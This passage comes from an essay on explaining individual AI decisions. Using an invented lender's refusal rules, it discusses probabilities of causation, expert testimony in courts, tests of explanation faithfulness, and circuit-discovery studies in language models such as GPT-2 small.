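Any verdict also depends on what the analyst treats as a variable. Halpern and Pearl point out that oxygen can't be a cause of a fire in a description that takes oxygen for granted. Similarly, if only the applicant's data can vary, the lender's 80% line will never appear among the causes, even for someone the lender refused at 81%. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgments of actual causation subjective. Halpern and Pearl consider the dependence an advantage because it directs the argument to which description of the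 world is better. They think people in legal disputes already argue about that all the time.

### How many refusals needed the component

An average limits how many refusals could have depended on a component, but it can't identify which ones did. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) uses the probability of necessity, which is the probability that, given that a factor was present and an outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the factor.

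Suppose researchers run a model on 100 applications and it refuses 80. They ablate one component, run the same 100 again, and it refuses 40. Each application belongs in one of four cells:

| | Refused when ablated | Accepted when ablated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when intact | 20 to 40 | 40 to 60 | 80 |
| Accepted when intact | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

At one extreme, the ablation reverses 40 refusals and causes no new ones. At the other, it reverses 60 refusals and turns all 20 acceptances into refusals. Between 40 and 60 of the 80 refusals therefore needed the component, which is 50% to 75%. Tian and Pearl give a general formula for experimental data. If *p* is the refusal rate with the component intact, *q* is the rate with it ablated, and PN is the probability of necessity, then:

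max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.4/0.8 and the upper bound is 0.6/0.8.

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same two percentages can narrow them without further assumptions. If we assume monotonicity, which here means that the ablation never turns an acceptance into a refusal, the probability of necessity is exactly 50%. Monotonicity holds for a rule that can only refuse people, like rule U. It is risky to assume for part of a neural network, because that part may push some applications towards refusal and others away from it. Even if the probability is exactly 50%, we cannot tell from it which 40 refusals needed the component.

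Courts have often used a related number, the relative risk, which is *p* divided by *q*. If it exceeds 2, the probability of necessity is above 50%, which meets the civil standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative, because the true probability can be well above the lower bound. If refusals fell only from 80% to 50%, the relative risk would be 1.6, but the component might still have been necessary for as many as 62.5% of the original refusals.

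The courts' criterion can attribute too many decisions to a general explanation. Dropping rule U would cut the lender's refusals from 200 to 40, a relative risk of 5. Under the criterion, rule U would count as the cause of all 200 refusals, including the 40 that would have happened without it.

Sorting the cases into groups can support stronger claims about individual cases. Suppose that 50 of the 100 applications come from existing customers, and that the ablation cuts their refusals from 50 to 0. Every one of those refusals needed the component, so in this group the average supports a claim about each person. Among the 50 new customers, refusals rise from 30 to 40. Only 10 of them are approved after the ablation, so the component was necessary for at most 10 of the original 30 refusals. Across both groups, the possible share of refusals that needed the component narrows from 50–75% to 62.5–75%.

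Real data seldom divide so neatly. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai bounded a related quantity, the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Without grouping the patients, the bounds were 0 and 0.237. Grouping lowered the upper bound to 0.168 but left the lower bound at 0.

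Knowing how people came to be exposed can also help. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients died with it and 14 in 1,000 died without it. That suggests the drug was responsible for only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

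The experiment implies that about 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug, and 28 non-users did die. Both users who died, including Mr A, would therefore have lived without it. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers to make the result this clear, but the example shows that an experiment can be accurate about patients in general and badly wrong about those who took the drug. An ablation study could mislead in the same way if its test cases differ from the applications a lender receives.

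### The same step in court

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, divide expert evidence into two kinds. Framework evidence describes what research has found in general, for example that witnesses are worse at identifying people of another race. Diagnostic evidence applies the research to the case, for example by claiming that this witness was mistaken. They argue that courts should assess the two separately. An expert needs sound general research to make a sound diagnosis, but having that research doesn't show that the expert can tell which cases fit it.

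US courts have been inconsistent about whether experts should apply general findings to the case at hand. Eyewitness researchers almost all say that their science cannot establish whether a particular witness is right, and most courts let them testify on that basis. But a North Carolina appeals court upheld a decision to exclude one such expert for not having interviewed the witnesses, watched them testify or visited the crime scene. Courts have often let fingerprint and firearms examiners say that the evidence could have come from only one finger or gun in the world. DNA experts, whose technology is much more powerful, say only how likely a random match would be. Faigman and colleagues conclude that judges mostly defer to whatever each profession usually claims.

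The procedure is clearest in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A plaintiff with leukaemia must first prove general causation, that the chemical causes leukaemia at comparable doses, and then specific causation, that it caused this plaintiff's leukaemia. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check the scientific validity of expert evidence. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases that discussed the distinction in substance before *Daubert* and 512 after.

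For the second step, experts usually start from the causes that general research supports and try to eliminate all but one, a method lawyers call differential etiology. The law review article *Differential Etiology* observes that the group studies behind such testimony investigate what effects a cause has, whereas a court needs to know what caused a particular effect. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience considers it "exceedingly difficult" to attribute a particular case of leukaemia to benzene. Elimination also works badly when two causes are present and either would have been enough on its own, because the expert can't rule out either.

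In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected an attempt to use general research as proof about one company. The sociologist William Bielby had applied general research on stereotyping to Wal-Mart's personnel policies and testified that they left the company vulnerable to gender bias. But he could not say how regularly stereotypes affected its employment decisions. The Court found his testimony far short of significant proof that Wal-Mart had a general policy of discrimination. An interpretability study that finds a model vulnerable to some bias would have the same weakness if it couldn't show how often the bias changed a decision.

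The psychologists Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida, whom Faigman and colleagues quote as opponents of their view, think this division is too strict. They argue that scientists apply general knowledge to particular circumstances all the time, so a qualified expert may give an opinion about an individual as long as it is probabilistic. That is reasonable for a statement like "there is at least an even chance that this refusal needed the component", if nothing else about the refusal is known. But it doesn't help a lender much, because a refusal notice must state the actual reasons, and a reason with an even chance of being false doesn't meet that requirement.

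Faigman and colleagues object to diagnoses of eyewitness error because experts have no protocol for making them and get no feedback on their mistakes. People who study AI models can get such feedback by running the model again.

### Running the same case twice

Mueller, Li and Pearl explain that experiments on populations can't establish what caused one individual's outcome because "we cannot test both possibilities for an individual". A patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it, but researchers can run the same application through a model twice, first with the model intact and then with one part of it changed. This is the best argument that research on the inside of models could produce reasons for individual decisions.

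Such a rerun closely follows Halpern and Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual, which keeps the background fixed, replaces one equation and solves the rest. In medicine, the equations are at best a rough description of the body, but a trained network is itself a set of equations. Its developer has all of them, so a rerun can calculate the answer instead of estimating it.

In the example of the 100 applications, the researchers have already run every application both ways, so they only need to compare the two outputs case by case instead of adding them up. They would then have a list of the refusals that needed the component, and an exact count of them, somewhere between 40 and 60. For a new applicant, they would need one more pair of runs.

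To reproduce the conditions of the original decision, the rerun must use the same weights (the numbers in the model that were set during training) and the exact input, including anything the lender's software added to the application. It must also control randomness, since many systems choose partly at random among possible outputs. The first run should change nothing, to confirm that the copy still produces a refusal for the applicant. Many organisations don't keep enough information to do this for old decisions.

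Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who saved the seed can repeat the same draws. Without the seed, repeated runs of one application give only refusal rates, which leaves the same uncertainty as rates across many applications. Suppose the application is refused in 80% of runs with the component intact and in 40% with it ablated. The probability that the original refusal needed the component is then between 50% and 75%, as it was for the group.

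Tian and Pearl also note that using their bounds to choose an action requires the background conditions to stay constant. They think this is realistic for physical devices, roughly true of patients and less true of economies. A saved copy of a model meets this condition very well, but a loan officer does not, because an officer asked months later to reconsider the same file without the unverified payslip may have new instructions or know that the applicant has complained.

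Researchers must also decide what to put in place of the part they remove. For an applicant at 91% utilisation who meets only rule U, replacing the 91% with 30% reverses the refusal, but replacing it with another applicant's 85% does not. Both results are correct, because the refusal depends on utilisation being high but not on it being exactly 91%. The choice is harder inside a network. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that no real application would produce, and the new output may then reflect that unrealistic state rather than what the part originally did.

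Redundant causes also remain a problem. For the applicant who meets both rules, reruns that remove one rule at a time would suggest that neither mattered, so someone has to think of removing both. A model with 100 candidate parts has 4,950 pairs, and its roughly 10³⁰ possible combinations are far too many to test. Model-level findings help because researchers who already know that rules U and T can each cause a refusal will know to test them together.

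A rerun can also give a definite result that doesn't help the applicant. "Component 7 was necessary for your refusal" may be true, but nobody can use it to correct a credit file or dispute a decision. Someone still has to work out what component 7 was responding to in this application.

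## What makes an explanation faithful

Rerunning an application can show which changes would reverse a refusal, but the applicant receives only a sentence in a letter. That sentence is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

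### A convincing letter with the wrong reason

Suppose the invented lender trains a second program on loan officers' past letters and has it write the refusal letters. One applicant has a ten-month-old file, no earlier loan and utilisation of 78%. The program writes that the applicant's card balances are too high for their limits. The applicant and a loan officer would probably both believe this, because 78% is high and lenders do worry about high utilisation. But Rule T caused the refusal, and utilisation played no part because the model's threshold is 80%. The letter-writing program had learned what refusal letters usually look like, and it had no access to the model's computation.

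Jacovi and Goldberg say that this kind of training produces plausible text with no guarantee of faithfulness. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Building the explanation into the model does not remove the risk. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, can give explanations unrelated to how they assign labels, even when they are designed to explain themselves.

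People can't find such errors by reading the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg want no human judgement in faithfulness tests, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared the words that people marked as supporting an answer with the words that several explanation methods picked out. On film reviews, a method based on attention (internal weights that set how strongly a network draws on each word) matched the human markings fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.417. LIME, which tests a model on altered copies of the text, scored 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 for random words. Yet deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the attention method's words, so the words that better matched the human markings mattered less to the model.

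An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw meaningful words highlighted, and so make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring whether explanations help people act, as well as whether they are faithful, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

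An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. If a credit agency records an applicant's utilisation as 91% when the true figure is 19%, and a lender refuses the application because of it, "utilisation" is a faithful reason for the mistaken refusal, and the applicant needs that reason to find the mistake.

Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, measured how far a faithful explanation can be from the truth about the world. Some sales forecasts come with an estimate of how much a promotion will add, which analysts get by running the model with and without it. Iyer tested these estimates on simulated stores where the true effects were known. When merchants scheduled promotions for weeks of high demand, the main model passed checks of stability, price direction and agreement with sales, but overstated what promotions added by 33% to 40%.

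### Three ways to score an explanation

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again. They have turned this idea into numbers in several ways that are not equivalent, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. Two of the most common formulas come from DeYoung and colleagues. Write *s*(*x*) for the model's score for the output in question, such as its probability of refusing application *x*, and *R* for the features that the explanation lists:

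comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

"*x* without *R*" is the input after the tester deletes the listed features or replaces them with something neutral. "*R* alone" keeps the listed features and removes everything else. If a model is 90% confident in a refusal, 30% confident without the listed features and 85% confident with only those features, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence depended on the listed features, and low sufficiency, meaning that those features support the output almost by themselves. An explanation that listed the whole input would do very well on both measures, so DeYoung and colleagues limit how many words an explanation may contain.

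Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test for feature attributions, which give each feature a number instead of just listing some of them:

infidelity = average over *I* of (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

*I* is a change to the input, drawn from a range of changes that the tester chooses. *φ* is the list of attributions. The product *φ*·*I* is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount that feature changed, and it is the change in score that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual change in the model's score. Squaring the difference makes every error positive and gives large errors extra weight. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

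*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses yes-or-no versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which suit the lender because its model only accepts or refuses. A reason scores 1 on sufficiency if the decision stays the same when only the listed features remain, and 1 on comprehensiveness if removing the listed features changes the decision. Removing a feature here means replacing it with a harmless value, such as utilisation of 30%, a five-year-old file or an earlier loan.

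| Rules the applicant meets | Reason in the notice | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and T | Utilisation | 1 | 0 |
| U and T | Utilisation, young file | 1 | 1 |
| T only | Utilisation | 0 | 0 |
| T only | Young file | 0 | 1 |
| T only | Young file, no earlier loan | 1 | 1 |

For the applicant who meets both rules, "utilisation" correctly gets a perfect score on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness, because either rule is enough without the other. For someone who meets only rule T, "young file" gets the opposite scores, because the refusal depended on both the young file and the lack of an earlier loan. A reason can also pass both tests and still be incomplete, as "utilisation, young file" does for the applicant who meets both rules, because it leaves out the lack of an earlier loan.

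Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. Suppose we code each of the three facts that count against the applicant who meets both rules as 1, and its harmless value as 0. If the tester alters one fact at a time, the refusal never changes. An attribution of zero to every fact, meaning that none of them mattered, has a perfect infidelity of 0, while giving utilisation all the credit scores 1/3. If the tester alters all three facts together, the refusal becomes an approval. Giving utilisation all the credit then scores a perfect 0, and the all-zero attribution scores 1. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods, including the Shapley values behind SHAP, each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes.

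### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is some case in which they put the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pairing of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using an invented model with four features that gives the input in question a score of 20. They compare three attributions and treat the two highest-rated features in each as the listed reasons:

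| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes first on one test, so the choice of test determines the winner here. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 are exactly how far the score falls when the tester removes each feature separately, so that attribution has zero infidelity when the tester changes one feature at a time. But the two features rated 12 and 3 produce a score of only 1 without the other features, so the same attribution has the worst sufficiency of the three.

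To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model
- the assessment rule, meaning what result counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the tester combines the results into one number

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, between the score on the full input and the score without the listed features, and any fall counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity averages the squared gap between the predicted and observed change in the score over many comparisons, and a larger average counts against the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form. Some check whether the attributions predict or track changes in the score. Others check whether the score moves when the tester disturbs the listed features. The rest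 check whether the score stays high when only the listed features remain, or stays the same when the tester disturbs everything else.

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other explanations for the disagreement. Researchers might mean different things by faithfulness, or their tests might measure the same thing with different errors. They think neither fits, because all eight tests check claims against the model's scores, but they check different claims. For example, "utilisation" in a refusal notice could mean that the refusal depended on utilisation, or that utilisation was enough for a refusal. Nobody can judge whether the reason is accurate without first deciding which meaning applies. They therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified". The test has to be chosen according to how people will use the explanation, including its form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

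For the applicant who meets both rules, this reasoning favours comprehensiveness. The official interpretation of Regulation B forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and someone who pays off the card and is then refused again has learned too little from the first notice. If a lender only had to show that it had grounds to refuse, sufficiency might be enough. But knowing what an explanation will be used for doesn't settle every question. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank procedure and found good reasons to compare a refused applicant with someone near the approval line, but no clear rule for factors that matter only in combination.

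Their argument is convincing for tests that compare outputs, but their framework admits only those tests. Lending software that stops as soon as rule U applies refuses the same people as a version that always checks both rules, so all eight tests would give the same results for both. But when utilisation is above 80%, "the software checked the age of your file" is true only of the version that checks both rules. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and these two programs are a counterexample. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could define faithfulness by whether the internal computation runs through the explanation. For people who study the inside of models, that is a real disagreement about what "faithfulness" means, and knowing what the explanation is for may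 not resolve it.

### Whether auditors can rely on the tests

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) draw a harsher conclusion from the conflicting scores, that the four tests they tried "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They ran the tests on explanations they considered perfect. Their models were decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple checks that anyone can read. They trained the trees on 50,000 synthetic images of shapes, then explained the outputs for 2,000 more images by marking the pixels that the tree had checked. On images with plain black backgrounds, the three tests with a perfect score of 1 gave averages of 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. The fourth test, Infidelity, has a perfect score of 0 but averaged 6.0.

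In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) also found that an explanation can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. They proved that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for one class of graph neural networks, and they argue that maximising faithfulness is not always a sensible goal.

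An auditor should take these results seriously, because a lender could report only the most flattering test.

But the decision-tree experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Suppose the lender's model is a tree that checks utilisation first and, for the applicant who meets both rules, refuses and stops there. "Utilisation" is then a perfect list of what the tree checked, but its comprehensiveness is zero because the refusal did not depend on utilisation. A low score here doesn't mean the test is broken. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also had to give each pixel a number, which they based on a criterion used in building the tree. That number need not predict how the output changes when someone alters the pixel, which is what infidelity measures.

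Because the results conflict, an auditor cannot accept an unqualified claim that an explanation is faithful. The auditor can still check a narrower claim, such as "the model would have approved this application with utilisation of 30% and a five-year-old file", because it specifies both the changed input and the expected result.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Testing even a narrow claim requires altering the input, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues repeated their experiment on images with textured backgrounds, where blacking out part of the image leaves a visible hole. With a black background, the result usually still looks like an ordinary image. On the textured images, one test's average fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and another's from 0.78 to 0.49, while average infidelity rose from 6 to 86 million. The remaining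 test's results barely changed. Both experiments used the same procedure to produce the explanations, so differences over what faithfulness means can't easily account for the drop.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the cause with a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a blank marker. The model never saw that marker during training, so its output for the marker depends largely on the random numbers it started with and on other training settings. The comprehensiveness formula then subtracts this more or less arbitrary output. A lender could have the same problem if it used a neural network and tested "utilisation" by blanking out every other field. No applicant submits a form like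 that, and two networks that agreed on every real application might disagree about it.

One reply is that if removing a feature changes the output, the removal caused the change, however strange the resulting input looks. Hase and colleagues accept this about a single trained model, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, not chance details of how its training began.

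Hase and colleagues propose adding texts with most of the words removed to the training data, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. It also lowered the comprehensiveness scores of explanations found by one simple search method by up to 24 points. They think ordinary models only look easier to explain, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. A lender could train its model this way before using it, but retraining would come too late to explain a past refusal, because the retrained network is not the model that refused the applicant.

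Large language models add further complications. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that deleting a comma can change an answer. A model may also still call a review positive after a researcher has removed every word that expresses an opinion. The explanation may have listed the wrong words, or the model may have relied on its general knowledge once the opinion words were missing. They conclude that existing tests of this kind don't suit explanations that language models write about their own answers. At a minimum, they want testers to allow for random variation between runs and to measure separately how sensitive a model is to trivial changes in wording.

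### What an average score says about one letter

Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average over many explanations. If the invented lender wrote "utilisation" in all 200 refusal notices, average sufficiency would be 0.90, because 180 of the applicants would still be refused on utilisation alone. Average comprehensiveness would be 0.80, because lowering utilisation would reverse 160 of the refusals. Both averages are high, even though the stated reason would be false for 20 applicants and incomplete for another 20.

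The lender can calculate how many notices fail a test from the average score only if the scores are yes-or-no, and even then it can't tell which ones fail. With graded scores, individual results can be far from the average. In the experiment with black backgrounds, infidelity averaged 6.0 but ranged from 0 to 481 for single images. An average can show that one explanation method usually does better than another on a given test.

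Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are calculated for each explanation before they are averaged, so the lender could test every notice before sending it and keep the results instead of relying on the average. Some other tests can't score a single explanation. ROAR, developed by Hooker and colleagues, removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the loss in accuracy. Hase and colleagues note that it can only assess large sets of explanations together.

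Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a method whose explanations are strictly faithful everywhere. They want researchers to develop graded measures of faithfulness instead, including ways to judge with some confidence whether the explanation of a specific decision is faithful.

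## What circuit studies show about single cases

To learn what happened inside a model, researchers usually look for a circuit, the subset of its internal parts that carries out a particular task. They nearly always find it by studying hundreds of examples together. Using the circuit to explain one output means applying a finding about many cases to a single case.

### How researchers find a circuit

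The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model's components pass numbers to one another along connections, and the circuit consists of the connections that matter for choosing the right name.

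Most studies follow the same workflow, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe and then criticise:

1. Choose a task and collect several hundred prompts for it.
2. Pair each prompt with an altered version that lacks the crucial clue. Here the altered version might use three different names, so that no name appears twice and no answer is right.
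3. Score every connection on every prompt. The score is how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls when the researchers swap the signal on that connection for the one from the altered prompt. A large model can have a million connections, so most studies estimate these effects mathematically instead of testing each connection.
4. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
5. Keep the connections with the highest averages.
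6. Ablate all the others, often by giving them signals from the altered prompts, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

The last step produces a faithfulness ratio, which applies the idea of sufficiency to a model's internal parts:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points in the full model, by 0 when researchers ablate every connection, and by 3.2 when they keep only the circuit. The faithfulness is then 3.2/4, or 0.8, and researchers generally aim for at least that. The ratio can be negative, and it can also exceed 1, because the right name sometimes leads by more in the circuit than in the full model.

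### What the averages leave out

A circuit can look like a good explanation on average without matching the model's behaviour on any single prompt. For example, a circuit with a ratio of 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half has an average of 0.9, but it overshoots on the first half and produces hardly any of the behaviour on the second.

Averaging each connection's scores across cases can remove the reason for an individual decision from the circuit. Suppose the invented lender uses a neural network with one connection for each of its two rules, and researchers look for the circuit behind its 200 refusals. Ablating the connection for rule U reverses 160 refusals, an average score of 0.8. Ablating the connection for rule T reverses 20, an average of 0.1. If the researchers keep only connections that score above 0.5, they discard the one for rule T. The remaining circuit still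 refuses 180 of the 200 applicants, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.9, but it doesn't refuse the 20 who were rejected only because of rule T, for whom "utilisation" is a false reason.

Wang and colleagues (2023), who worked out the GPT-2 circuit by hand, reported that it recovered 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit and found it faithful on average but not on many single prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

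The average also depended on details of the method. It rose when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated at every word instead of only the words the circuit specified. It also depended on whether they averaged each prompt's ratio of circuit lead to model lead or divided the average leads. If the right name's lead is 1 in the model and 1.6 in the circuit on one prompt, and 4 and 0.8 on another, the two ratios average 0.9, but dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 0.48.

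Researchers concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts can't be identified without specifying the ablation method. One of their examples is a tiny, hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Ablating it by setting its signal to zero destroys information the model needs, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Ablating it by substituting the signal from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so under that method the connection is not part of the circuit.

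Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless. They tested whether the extremes came from averaging connection scores across prompts, which might suit some prompts better than others, by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. The scores still varied enormously. For one prompt, the distance between the ratio and its ideal value of 1 was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit.

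Wu and colleagues traced the worst ratios to the denominator, which is how far the model's output shifts when the original prompt replaces the altered one. The numerator is the same shift in the circuit, so a perfect match gives a ratio of 1. Suppose the shift is 0.01 in the model and 0.21 in the circuit. The ratio is 21, which is 20 away from the ideal. On another prompt the shift is 0.80 in the model and 0.50 in the circuit, so the ratio is 0.625, only 0.375 away from the ideal. The first result looks more than 50 times worse, even though the circuit's error was smaller, at 0.20 rather than 0.30. In Wu and colleagues' data, the worst ratios came from prompts where the model's own shift was close to zero, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

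They also explain why circuits of a fixed size get worse ratios on such prompts. When a prompt has a strong effect on the output, a few connections contribute most of it. When the effect is weak, those few contribute much less but the many minor connections contribute about the same amount, so a circuit with a fixed number of connections leaves out a larger share of the total. The correlations supporting this explanation held up well across all the phrasings of three tasks in two small models. Comparing ratios between prompts therefore doesn't show which prompt has the better circuit.

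This removes the most alarming numbers, but small gaps can still matter. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer. If a lender refuses applicants whose probability of default is above 10%, a circuit that predicts 9.9% where the model predicts 10.1% is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but it would approve an applicant the model would refuse. A better test for explaining decisions is to count how often the circuit and the model give the same answer.

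### Circuits do badly on the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that count separately for right and wrong answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table compares the hand-made circuit with circuits from three automated methods, all tested by replacing the ablated signals with averages.

| Circuit | Faithfulness ratio | Model's right answers reproduced | Model's wrong answers reproduced |
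|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would have reproduced about half of the wrong answers. The high ratios are possible because the model rarely makes mistakes. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts and explain none of its mistakes.

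This matters for disputes because people usually challenge decisions they believe are wrong. If a network wrongly refuses an applicant, but the circuit that is supposed to explain its refusals would have approved the application, that circuit can't be the reason for the refusal.

The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. In one set of multiple-choice science questions, the model's mistakes made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a small circuit reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving mistakes half the total weight during the search for a GPT-2 circuit raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

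Close calls explain some of the gap. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, and a slight difference between circuit and model can then change which answer scores higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins. The gap remained in all the GPT-2 tests shown above, but it shrank or disappeared in several others. In one of those, a circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, about the same as its 54.9% for mistakes. The circuit was unreliable on close calls whether the model was right or wrong, which should concern an applicant near a lender's threshold.

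In one case study, researchers searched for the parts missing from a hand-made circuit. They added 63 parts, each an attention head (a component that moves information between words) at one position in the sentence. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind typically reached 29%, so the improvement didn't come just from making the circuit bigger.

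Some of the missing parts carried information about the object in the sentence, which doesn't affect the right answer. When the researchers replaced what the added parts read from a word like "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. An explanation of how the model usually succeeds would leave out this influence, although it helped cause those particular mistakes.

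### One task, several mechanisms

The usual workflow returns one circuit even if the model handles different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was remembering where things are. A typical prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model then has to complete a sentence about what box D contains. They found circuits for each task alone and for an equal mixture of both, then measured the faithfulness of every circuit on each task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters:

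| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, so the model apparently handles them differently. But the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Someone who saw only the last row could conclude that the model has one mechanism for everything in the dataset. A circuit for "refusals" could combine rules U and T in the same way and score highly without showing which rule applied to whom.

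Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in phrasing, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One model's circuit for retrieving the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

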